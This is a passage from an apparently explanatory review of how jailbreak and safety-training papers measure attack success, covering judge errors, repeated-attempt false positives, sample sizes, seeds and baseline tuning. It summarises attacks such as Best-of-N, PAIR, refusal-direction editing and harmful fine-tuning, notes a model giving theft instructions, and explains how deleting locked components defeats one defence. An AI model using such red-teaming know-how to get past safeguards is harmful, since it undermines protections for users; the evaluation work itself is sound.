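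The answers explain much of this. Of the 50 answers from the Vicuna model that went to the classifier, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Qwen3 wasn't always the strictest of the three, however. It labeled 37.3% of attempts successful for an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, while the classifier labeled none successful.

### An audit with human labels

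The largest human check is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, five attacks, and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid people who had passed a short quiz to label the other 4,272. Each answer received a score from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. An answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

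Four judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified requests, and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the cut-off score didn't help. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

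To save effort, the researchers labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are the most common answers and the easiest to classify, so the judges' accuracy over all answers would probably be much higher than these figures. The audit also can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT's judge missed. But errors on flagged answers matter most, because those are the answers counted in an attack success rate.

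How often the flags were right is unclear, because the paper's counts and percentages don't match. It describes the labelled answers as "harmful (1437, 78%) and harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22% of the total. About one flag in five was right if the counts are correct, and nearly four in five if the percentages are. Anyone who wants to use the audit to correct a published attack success rate would have to check the released data to find out which.

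### Why a change of style changes the score

A harm judge never observes harm directly. StrongREJECT's written instructions ask whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so and 0 if not), and how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which requires s and c to add up to more than 6. All three ratings depend partly on how an answer is written, and safety training changes how a model writes. A fine-tuned judge has a similar weakness, because it learned from ordinary answers and a defended model may produce text unlike any of them.

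Circuit breakers can make a model answer harmful requests with garbled text. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work by Hughes and colleagues in which judges wrongly flagged answers from circuit breaker models more often than answers from the baselines, which would make the defence look worse than it is. Refusal fine-tuning teaches models to apologize, and an apologetic tone can make a defence look better than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

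Brugere and colleagues found both kinds of error by hand. They gave 500 harmful requests to models trained with INSEP and with ART, another defence against abliteration, and checked the answers for refusals using both a list of stock phrases and a language model. Then they read every answer on which the two methods disagreed.

| Defence | Disagreements | Language model wrong | Phrase list wrong | Unclear |
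|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 54 | 41 | 12 | 1 |
| ART | 180 | 0 | 173 | 7 |

Most of the language-model detector's errors on INSEP were harmful answers that it marked as refusals. In one, the model being tested called stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations "a fun and festive topic", advised the user to consider the law, and then gave instructions. ART's answers were mostly evasions, in which the model offered to help but said it didn't understand the request. The phrase list counted these as compliance because they contain no stock refusal phrase. ART's compliance rate was 98% according to the phrase list and 63% according to the language-model detector. Neither detector was better for both defences, so a comparison that used only one would have favoured one defence.

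Uneven errors can create an advantage from nothing. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a judge reports:

reported rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Here α is the true share of harmful answers, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose that FERN and adversarial training both give harmful answers to 20% of requests. FERN's answers read oddly, so the judge catches only 40% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1.25% of the harmless ones. For adversarial training, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 7.5%. The reported rates are then 9% and 24%, as in FERN's abstract, although the two models are equally unsafe.

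### False successes add up

Many attacks keep trying until the judge reports a success, so even a rare mistake can matter. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one such error in 60 attempts at a request is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. A model that never produced a harmful answer would therefore appear to fail on almost half of the requests. With 250 attempts per request, it would appear to fail on 92%.

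The distortion is largest for the safest models, because the attack runs longest against them. Suppose one defence truly fails on 60% of requests within 60 attempts and another never fails. The judge's errors add 45 points to the perfect defence's measured failure rate but only about 18 to the weak one's, since they can affect only the 40% of requests that the weak defence withstood. The measured gap is therefore about 33 points, when the true gap is 60.

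In practice, errors aren't independent. A model tends to answer the same request in similar ways, and a judge that is right about one answer is likely to be right about the next. The true effect is therefore somewhere between 1% and 45%, and researchers would have to read the answers to find out where.

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be large. They sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack. Judged by keyword matching, every request succeeded at least once. The figure was 80% with the classifier, 50% with Qwen3 and about 42% in one researcher's informal reading. Some of the successes were therefore real, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe. But by the informal reading, more than half of the requests that succeeded under keyword matching never really did.

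*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar problem with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that humans agreed were harmful. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have produced a harmful one than a request with only one.

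### Checking the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge. This takes little compute compared with running the attacks, and if two judges rank the methods differently, readers know not to trust the ranking. Agreement is less informative, because judges in the human audit sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a kind of request and were still wrong. Averaging their scores didn't make them match human ratings. The judges also tended to misjudge the same answers, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most judges share. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three had all misjudged.

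Human checking is the only remedy that measures the errors directly. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. Which 100 matters, because a random sample from a safe model will contain very few flagged answers. It is better to read 50 that the judge flagged and 50 that it passed, and then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 9% of FERN's answers, and a reader finds that 40 of the 50 flagged answers are harmful and 3 of the 50 others are too. The estimate is

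0.09 × 40/50 + 0.91 × 3/50 = 12.7%

Reading only the flagged answers would have lowered the rate to 7.2% and missed the larger error. But an estimate that depends on 3 answers out of 50 is imprecise, so reading 100 answers can expose a badly biased judge but can't settle a difference of a few percentage points. The baseline needs the same check, and the people reading the answers shouldn't know which method produced each one. They also need a written definition of harm, since people can disagree as easily as automated judges about whether partial or useless help counts as harmful.

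For attacks that make many attempts, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flags are right and the errors are independent, the chance that the model really failed at least once is 50% with one flag and 97% with five. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending the unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, to see how many successes come from repetition alone.

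Choosing requests that are easier to judge helps only a little. When the audit's researchers selected the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, average accuracy rose only to 70%. Those requests also aren't necessarily the ones that matter.

Coherence checks can detect a defence that produces gibberish, which a harm judge may score as harmful or harmless. They would not have flagged ART, whose answers on Llama 3.2 1B were 98% coherent but only 67% direct, or INSEP's instructions for stealing decorations, which were perfectly coherent. Coherence and directness scores usually come from another language model, so some of the 100 hand-checked answers should be used to test that model too.

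## Seeds, sample sizes and uncertainty

Researchers could compare FERN with adversarial training using an accurate judge, equal attackers and equal tuning, and still find a gap of several points between two equally safe methods. Results vary by chance with the choice of prompts, the sampled answers and the training run, and each source of variation needs a different kind of repetition.

| Source of chance | How to measure it | What reduces it |
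|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Calculate it from how much scores vary between prompts | More prompts, and the same prompts for both methods |
| Answers | Run the same model on the same prompts again | More answers per prompt |
| Training | Retrain with new seeds and test on the same prompts | More training runs |

For one method tested on n prompts, with K answers per prompt from each of S training runs, the variance of the average score is roughly

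P/n + A/(nKS) + T/S

where P, A and T are the variances due to prompts, answers and training. Ten thousand prompts do nothing to reduce T/S, and fifty training runs do nothing to reduce P/n.

Repeating a test on the same prompts can't show how much the choice of prompts affected the result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each answer a given question the same way every time and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Rerunning the test would always give 50 and 52, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Error bars from five reruns on the same 40 prompts likewise omit the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts.

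### How many prompts a comparison needs

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, as Beyer and colleagues calculate. A comparison is less certain still, because both rates are uncertain. To detect a difference between true rates p and q with 80% power, meaning in 80% of such experiments, each method needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

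prompts. This assumes independent samples and the usual 5% significance threshold. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which correspond to the threshold and the power.)

| True attack success rates | Prompts needed per method |
|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 |
| 24% and 9%, as in FERN's abstract | 92 |
| 20% and 10% | 196 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. Starting from a rate of 50%, a test with 40 prompts can reliably detect a fall of about 29 percentage points, one with 50 prompts a fall of about 26, one with 100 a fall of about 19, and one with 159 a fall of about 15. Very safe models are the hardest to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) estimates that HarmBench's 400 prompts would detect a halving of a 1% harm rate less than a fifth of the time.

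Many tests also contain fewer independent prompts than they seem to, because they combine a few jailbreak templates with many requests. If each template appears in m prompts and results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 templates, 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

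Even papers that calculate their statistical power can get it wrong. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether AI agents leak private information, reports that 117 cases are enough to detect a difference of 11.7 points between two leak rates. The effect size it lists, 0.259, matches the standard formula for comparing one sample with a known rate. For two samples of 117, the formula gives 0.366, or a difference of about 17 points. This kind of mistake halves the number of cases a study seems to need. Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports an error of the same size in a common shortcut for planning comparisons on shared prompts, and in widely used software.

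Small tests also need different formulas for their uncertainty intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that the usual error bars, which assume a bell curve, are unreliable for small tests. If an attack fails on all 40 prompts, for example, those error bars have zero width, but an exact calculation shows that the true success rate could be as high as 7%.

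### Testing both methods on the same prompts

Suppose that an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 prompts against the baseline and on 10 of 100 against the new method. If the researchers used different prompts for each method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. Now suppose they used the same prompts, and the attack succeeded on 8 against both models, on 12 against only the baseline and on 2 against only the new method. The interval narrows to 2.9 to 17.1 points, because prompts that are easy to attack on both models no longer add to the uncertainty. With that much overlap, about 100 shared prompts give 80% power to detect the difference, whereas separate sets would need 196 prompts per method.

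McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts on which the methods differ. These split 12 to 2, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 1.3% of the time. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) applies this test to a defence for AI agents in 15 combinations of model and task area. The improvement was significant in 13 of them. In the other two, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time even without the defence.

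Pairing helps more when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, which is more likely if they share a starting model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training. Two copies of one base model, trained with different seeds, had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.98 across prompts. The correlation was 0.81 for two base models pretrained separately on the same data. Models trained with different safety methods will probably have less similar weak points than these, even if they share a starting model.

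Pairing might have changed one well-known result. The comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Guan and colleagues comes from OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules before answering. The paper claimed that o1 both resisted jailbreaks better and over-refused less than rival models. Beyer and colleagues tested both differences on the public datasets, using their readings of the chart:

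| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| The same, human reviewers | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. On the public data alone, the claim that o1 is better on both counts does not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's findings sound, because OpenAI also tested on larger internal datasets.

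However, they treated the two models' results as independent, even though both models answered the same prompts. o1 refused 18 of the harmless prompts and Claude refused 28. If Claude refused at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 refused, a paired test would give a p-value below 0.05 for the difference in over-refusal. A chart doesn't show how many prompts both models refused, which is a good reason to publish results for each prompt.

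### Sampling more than one answer

Many safety tests take a single answer at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness, but not all. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5 to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance across five runs at temperature zero, depending on the model, and 12 to 24% did so at temperature one. Inconsistent judging caused some of these switches.

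Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it changes what the test measures. For example, suppose a model's first word determines whether it complies, and it complies with each harmful prompt 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would refuse every time and look perfectly safe.

Averaging several answers per prompt is the better remedy. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. When an attack takes 20 minutes per prompt, a few extra answers add almost nothing to the running time.

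Averaging several answers per question helps most when combined with pairing. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result with separate samples and one answer per question. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gains on safety tests may differ.

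If a study collects five answers to each of 100 prompts, researchers should average the answers for each prompt before calculating a confidence interval, because the 500 answers are not independent. They also shouldn't compare this average with a rate that counts a prompt as broken if any of its answers is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, one that wraps requests in fiction and one that rewords them.

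### Training the same method again

A new training seed can change a model's answers to many prompts at once, so testing more prompts doesn't average out the effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of 440 harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Randomness in the model's answers may explain part of this gap, but on its own it would typically produce a difference of less than 5 points between the highest and lowest of five scores.

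That experiment measured how ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, whereas Chang and colleagues measured how seeds affect safety training itself. They attribute 49% of the variance in jailbreak success rates across their models to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the seed used in post-training, which included the safety training. Combined with their other figures, this implies that the post-training seed typically moves a model's score by about 2 points. Two equally good methods, each used once on the same base model, could then differ by up to 6 points because of the seed alone. This is a rough guide, since the models had only 1 billion parameters and the 19% could plausibly be anything from 11% to 37%.

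The 32% matters for broader claims because a comparison on one base model, however many seeds it uses, shows only which method suits that model. Showing that a method is better in general requires comparisons on several base models.

Over-refusal may vary even more between seeds than harm does. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three versions of its training method on Qwen3 8B. The largest gap between seeds at any stage of training was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest. Researchers who match two methods on over-refusal should therefore match averages over several seeds.

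*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how uncertain results can be without repetition. The study combined two defences against harmful fine-tuning, Vaccine and Booster, and tested each model on ten prompts after an attack. Booster alone still refused five of the ten prompts, while the combination refused two. An exact test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.35, and the interval around Booster's 50% refusal rate runs from 24% to 76%.

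They had also trained the combined defence a second time with identical settings, and that model refused 40%. The 20-point gap between the two runs is larger than many published improvements, but it is a difference of only two answers. Each run also sampled its answers at random, so the gap may have nothing to do with training. Their moderation score, which rates how harmful the text is from 0 to 1, was steadier, at 0.315 in one run and 0.329 in the other. Booster alone scored 0.401, but with only one run, we can't tell how much its score would vary.

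A few runs per method can give strong evidence when the gap is large. If two methods are equally good, the probability that every run of the new one beats every run of the baseline is 1 in 6 with two runs each, 1 in 20 with three, 1 in 70 with four and 1 in 252 with five. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares training a selected set of a model's components with training random sets of the same size. On Llama, the worst run with selected components had an attack success rate of 8.81%, and the best of 18 random runs had 11.32%. With four selected runs, the probability of a separation this complete arising by chance is about 1 in 7,300. *SafeEvo* also resampled its 159 prompts to check that the result didn't depend on a few of them.

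### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues want larger datasets but also give the case for small ones. Strong attacks need so much compute per prompt that requiring 400 prompts would exclude many academic groups. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly, and a large enough effect will show up even in a small test. Carefully chosen subsets can also help, since 100 selected questions can closely approximate a model's score on the more than 15,000 in MMLU.

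A small sample can be enough to detect a large effect, as the 40-prompt test of CAT and R2D2 by Xhonneux and colleagues shows. Under PAIR, CAT had a 30-point advantage, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 47 points, so the advantage is very unlikely to be luck in the choice of prompts. Under GCG, R2D2 had a 5-point advantage, but this came from two successful attacks on CAT and none on R2D2, which is almost no evidence about which model resists GCG better.

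Small tests are also enough to show that a defence fails. If an adaptive attack works on 45 of 50 prompts, its true success rate is almost certainly above 75%. But small tests can't show that a defence nearly always holds. They also can't show that two methods are equally safe, because they usually find no significant difference even when a sizeable one exists.

Chosen subsets are safe only under narrower conditions. Researchers have to pick the subset before seeing either method's results, and they usually pick it using older models. If a new defence fails on different prompts from those models, results on the subset could be badly misleading. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each benchmark should include a small fixed subset for development, but that papers should still use the full set for their main claims. With a fixed subset, later researchers also wouldn't have to rerun every baseline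 on another paper's selection of 50 prompts.

### Reporting a difference with its interval

The following procedure covers all three sources of chance:

1. **Choose the number of prompts from the smallest difference that would matter**, using the formula above. If the budget allows only 50 prompts, the paper should state how large a difference they can detect.
2. **Train each method with at least three new seeds, and preferably five**, after fixing the settings. The winning run from the tuning search doesn't count as one of them.
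3. **Test every model on the same prompts**, with the same number of answers per prompt and at the temperature that users will get.
4. **Average the results for each prompt** over answers and seeds, then subtract one method's average from the other's. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of prompts, is the standard error due to prompts. If the prompts share templates, the calculation should treat each template's prompts as a group.
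5. **Add the uncertainty from training.** If the overall scores of the S runs have standard deviations a and b for the two methods, the combined standard error is √(prompt error² + a²/S + b²/S). The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus about two of these.

Suppose that five runs of FERN have attack success rates of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11%, and five runs of adversarial training have 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28%. The averages are 9% and 24%, and the standard deviations are 1.6 and 3.2 points. With 200 shared prompts and a standard deviation of 35 points in the differences between prompts, the error due to prompts is 2.5 points. The combined error is 3.0 points, so the interval runs from 9 to 21. (This is slightly too wide, because randomness in the answers enters both parts.)

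FERN's abstract could then report that attack success fell by 15 points (95% interval 9 to 21; 200 shared prompts, five training runs per method). The interval accounts only for random variation, so the true difference could still fall outside it if the judge is biased or the baseline is badly tuned.

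## How often safety papers meet these standards

Two published surveys count methodological faults in research on language model safety and security. Both found that papers often leave out details or tests that readers need, but neither recorded whether researchers had tuned their baselines or matched the compute of the methods they compared. Finding out requires a closer reading of individual papers, which often omit this information.

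### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, drawn from eight leading conferences, four on computer security and four on software engineering. A keyword search produced more than 1,000 candidates, and the team kept papers that either tested the safety or security of language models or used the models for security work, such as finding flaws in code.

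Fifteen researchers coded the papers. Two of them read each paper independently, then discussed any differences, and a larger group decided the cases they couldn't settle. For each of nine pitfalls, the researchers recorded whether it was present, partly present, likely present, absent, irrelevant or impossible to judge from the text. They also noted whether the paper discussed it. The table shows only the clear cases.

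| Pitfall | Papers where it was present | Papers among these that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data scraped from the internet without checks | 3 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels or verdicts from a language model | 8 | 5 |
| Test material in the training data | 15 | 7 |
| Training on text that other models wrote | 10 | 0 |
| Reliance on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 |
| Inputs too long for the model | 14 | 6 |
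| One fixed or inadequate prompt for every model | 13 | 3 |
| Conclusions about models the researchers didn't test | 14 | 3 |
| No exact identification of the model | 53 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present. That result depends heavily on the last row, because 62 papers fully or partly failed to identify the models they used. The papers discussed only 41 of their 261 pitfalls (15.71%), counting partial and likely cases.

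A paper can have a pitfall and still reach correct results. For example, the survey counts any training on text written by other models as a pitfall, although safety researchers routinely train on refusals that a language model wrote. Counting these cases doesn't establish whether the practice did any harm in the ten papers.

Fourteen of the papers were about the safety of generative AI. They had an average of just under two of the nine pitfalls each, for a total of 25 out of a possible 126 (19.84%). The rate for all 72 papers was about the same. The sample leaves out machine learning conferences, where many safety training methods appear, and it ends in 2024.

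Four of the nine pitfalls can directly distort a comparison between safety methods: unchecked verdicts, a fixed prompt, conclusions about untested models, and unidentified models. None covers baseline tuning, attack budgets, training cost, seeds or over-refusal. The invented FERN paper could avoid all nine and still compare its method with an untuned baseline.

Evertz and colleagues also measured how much results can vary when a paper doesn't identify the exact version of a model. They gave each model a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks extracted the key from one release of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 4.6% of attempts and from another in 16.1%. For CodeLlama 7B compressed to 8 bits per weight, the rate was 14% in one public distribution and 63% in another. A paper that tested its baseline on the more vulnerable copy and its own method on the less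 vulnerable one could report a gain of 49 percentage points even if the method had no effect.

The version of the model used as a judge also matters. When Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on detecting hateful posts, three releases in the GPT-4 series detected 82%, 41% and 62% of them. The results of a safety paper that uses a hosted model as its judge could also change with the model's version.

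### A survey of eight earlier defences

Brugere and colleagues' paper on INSEP, the defence against editing refusals out of a model's weights, includes a smaller survey of how the inventors of eight earlier defences tested them. Most of the eight were designed against this kind of editing. The others, including Booster and latent adversarial training (LAT), address harmful fine-tuning or attacks on a model's internal states.

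Of the eight papers, only the one on LAT varied the training seed. Another repeated one attack three times but trained its defence once. One paper compared its defence with no published rival, and the papers on LAT and circuit breakers compared theirs only with R2D2. The other five used two to four rivals. The survey lists three of the eight as measuring whether the defended model still answered harmless requests.

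The survey also covers seven attacks that edit refusals out of a model, and six of them were tested only on undefended models in the papers that introduced them. A new defence and a new attack could both look successful because nobody had tested them against each other.

The survey is useful for one research area, but it isn't a neutral sample. Brugere and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they chose points of comparison on which their own evaluation does well. The survey also lists the rivals each paper tested against, which is little evidence of their quality. A paper with four badly tuned rivals would look better in this survey than a paper with one good rival. The LAT entry names only R2D2 because the survey counts published defences, but the most informative baseline in that paper was ordinary refusal fine-tuning.

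### Four papers from 2026

A closer reading of four recent papers gives a better idea of how researchers treat their baselines. One is the INSEP paper. The others are:

- Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, train an attacking model and a defending model against each other, rewarding the attacker for variety and replaying its old attacks to the defender.
- Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, introduce SafeReAct, which restores refusals in models that lost them during training for reasoning or medicine.
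- Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train a model to behave as it would with a written safety policy in its prompt.

These are a convenience sample of papers that propose a safety training method and compare it with earlier ones. Four papers are too few to show how common any practice is. In the table, "no" means the paper's account rules the practice out, and "not stated" means the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell.

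| Practice | INSEP | DACE | SafeReAct | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the rivals' best settings | For four of six rivals | No, most scores quoted from an earlier paper | Not stated | Not stated |
| Equal tuning budget | In that search, but not in the main tables | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Several training seeds | Yes, three | For one of three models | No | Not stated |
| Over-refusal measured for every method | Yes | For all but two rivals | For its own method only | Yes |
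| Adaptive attack | Partly | Partly | No | No |

The INSEP paper shows how much tuning competing methods can change their results. Brugere and colleagues first ran each competing method with its published default settings. On Qwen 2.5 7B, circuit breakers had a composite score of 0.459, slightly below the undefended model's 0.471, so the method seemed not to help. The team then trained 100 models with each of five methods, including INSEP, while varying the settings. The best circuit breaker score in this search was 0.763.

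INSEP had scored 0.864 at its defaults, so its lead over the best rival shrank from 0.26 to 0.10. The comparison is imperfect, because the rival's score, as the best of many tries, probably benefits from luck, and the search may have improved INSEP's score as well. But the main tables compare INSEP, whose defaults drew on extensive experiments with its training data, with rivals at their published defaults. Three of the six rivals, including circuit breakers, weren't designed for this threat. Readers who saw only those tables would greatly overestimate INSEP's advantage on this model.

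The SafeReAct paper also compares its method with circuit breakers, which Li and colleagues trained with the LoRA settings and layers they had chosen for SafeReAct. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen, the share of harmful answers on the JailbreakBench benchmark went from 45% to 47%, so circuit breakers again seemed useless. Li and colleagues suggest that the method's training examples don't resemble the way Qwen-based models write. Judging by the INSEP search, it's also possible that the settings didn't suit the model. The two papers used different models and attacks, so only a search over settings on this model could settle the question.

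SafeReAct received more tuning than the methods it was compared with. It removes the neurons most involved in reasoning from a copy of the model, which makes the copy refuse harmful requests again, and then trains the full model to imitate the copy on such requests. Li and colleagues used results on JailbreakBench to choose the settings that determine which neurons to remove, and JailbreakBench is also one of the tests in their main table. They also tried four values of α, a number that scales the training loss. At the default value, the Qwen-based model solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, one point below its score before treatment. At the other three values, it solved 86 to 88%.

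The claim that SafeReAct barely affects reasoning therefore depends partly on a value of α that happens to do best on the reported test. The safety results depend less on α. SafeReAct produced harmful answers on JailbreakBench 0 or 1% of the time at every value of α, compared with 8% for the better of the two competing methods on the same model.

### Quoted scores

Yu and colleagues took most of their scores for competing methods from the paper that introduced MAGIC, the closest earlier method to DACE. As a check, they trained MAGIC themselves and compared eleven safety and over-refusal scores with the published ones. The average difference was 0.34 points and the largest was 0.75.

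This is good evidence that they could reproduce MAGIC, though it doesn't show that MAGIC's settings were optimal. The check also covered only the fixed benchmarks. Yu and colleagues claim that DACE resists unseen automated attacks, such as PAIR, but they don't describe a similar check of the MAGIC scores they quote for that comparison. GPT-4o judged those attacks, so a change in the hosted model between the two sets of tests could have affected the gap between the DACE and MAGIC scores.

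On the fixed benchmarks, the judge was the same model that had supplied DACE's training reward, so DACE had been trained to score well with that judge. Yu and colleagues re-scored the answers with two other judges and report that DACE kept its advantage over MAGIC. They acknowledge that different judges may share blind spots.

Quoting a baseline score from another paper is riskier when nobody reruns the test. The DACE and PolicyAlign papers both test the undefended Qwen 2.5 7B on WildJailbreak with a judge from the Qwen3Guard family. The attack success rate is 70.1% in the DACE paper and 62.3% in the PolicyAlign paper. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the rates are 58.3% and 47.8%. The two teams may have used different selections of prompts or counted borderline answers differently. A paper that quoted its baseline from the DACE paper and tested its own method the way the PolicyAlign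 paper did could appear to gain about 8 to 10 points even if the method had no effect.

### Good baselines without tuning details

PolicyAlign has the best choice of baselines among the three papers that report no search. Wu and colleagues include the undefended model, with and without the policy in its prompt, and supervised fine-tuning on safe answers from their own data generator. They also test random selection of training instructions in place of their own selection method, using the same training budget. They compare PolicyAlign with supervised fine-tuning at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, which shows that its advantage doesn't depend on one amount of data.

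The PolicyAlign paper doesn't report the rival methods' settings or whether they were tuned, and it doesn't mention training seeds. On Qwen 2.5 7B, PolicyAlign's attack success rate averaged 6.95% over four tests, compared with 7.50% for the strongest rival. A different seed or learning rate could easily reverse a gap that small.

PolicyAlign had a larger advantage on harmless prompts, answering 88.8% of those in XSTest compared with 82.0% for the same rival. But *Safety for Whom?* found an 8-point difference on XSTest between two seeds of one method. These results make PolicyAlign promising but are not enough to rank it above a well-tuned rival.

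### Costs in different units

The papers rarely report resource use in a form that readers can compare. Li and colleagues state that SafeChain, a rival of SafeReAct, takes more than ten times as many resources to train, but they don't give a unit. Wu and colleagues report average training times of about 10 A100-hours for 7-billion-parameter models and 16 for 14-billion-parameter models, but they don't break these down by method.

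Yu and colleagues calculate that DACE adds about 25% to the number of answers the models generate per round, because it replays 32 old attacks alongside every 64 new ones when it trains the defender. They don't give running times. The extra answers mean that DACE and MAGIC did not have equal compute. Giving MAGIC about 25% more training would help show whether DACE's advantage comes from its new ideas or from more training.

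The FLOP counts that He and colleagues published for every method are an exception.

### Attacks that papers leave out

INSEP and DACE each get a "partly" for adaptive attacks because some of the attacks adjust to the defended model. The attacks on INSEP search for the layer where editing removes the most refusals, and several of the attacks on DACE revise their prompts based on the model's answers. But these are general-purpose attacks, not ones designed to exploit the new defences. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who re-optimizes the refusal direction on the defended model.

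The INSEP paper also leaves harmful fine-tuning out of its main evaluation and reports the results in an appendix. It explains that harmful fine-tuning is a separate threat from the one INSEP addresses, and that testing it doesn't distinguish between defences. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, the seven defended models had harm scores between 0.705 and 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. Even Booster, which was designed to resist this attack, scored 0.759. The test can't rank the defences because they all fail it, but anyone planning to release a model's weights would want to know the result.

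Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, exclude the most obvious attack by assumption. They insert two components after a model's last layer to prevent harmful fine-tuning. The first computes

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

where h is the model's internal state for a token and W is a fixed matrix. They choose W so that hW is close to zero for harmful examples. Every term in the gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so these examples send almost no training signal back to the rest of the model. The second component then reverses the change to h, which keeps the model's answers almost the same.

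The attacker may retrain the rest of the model, but Huang and colleagues rule out deleting, bypassing, replacing or retraining these two components because they expect this to require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Since the second component restores the original internal state, an attacker who could delete both would have essentially the original model and could train it further without obstruction. The protection therefore depends on whether a developer can lock the components in place, for instance by encryption. Huang and colleagues state this assumption openly, but a table that listed only the attack success rate after fine-tuning would omit it. They describe their method as a mechanism for releases with locked components, not a finished product.

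### What authors answer in checklists

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rejects papers that don't include its checklist. The DACE and SafeReAct papers both include it, so readers can compare each paper's checklist answers with its content.

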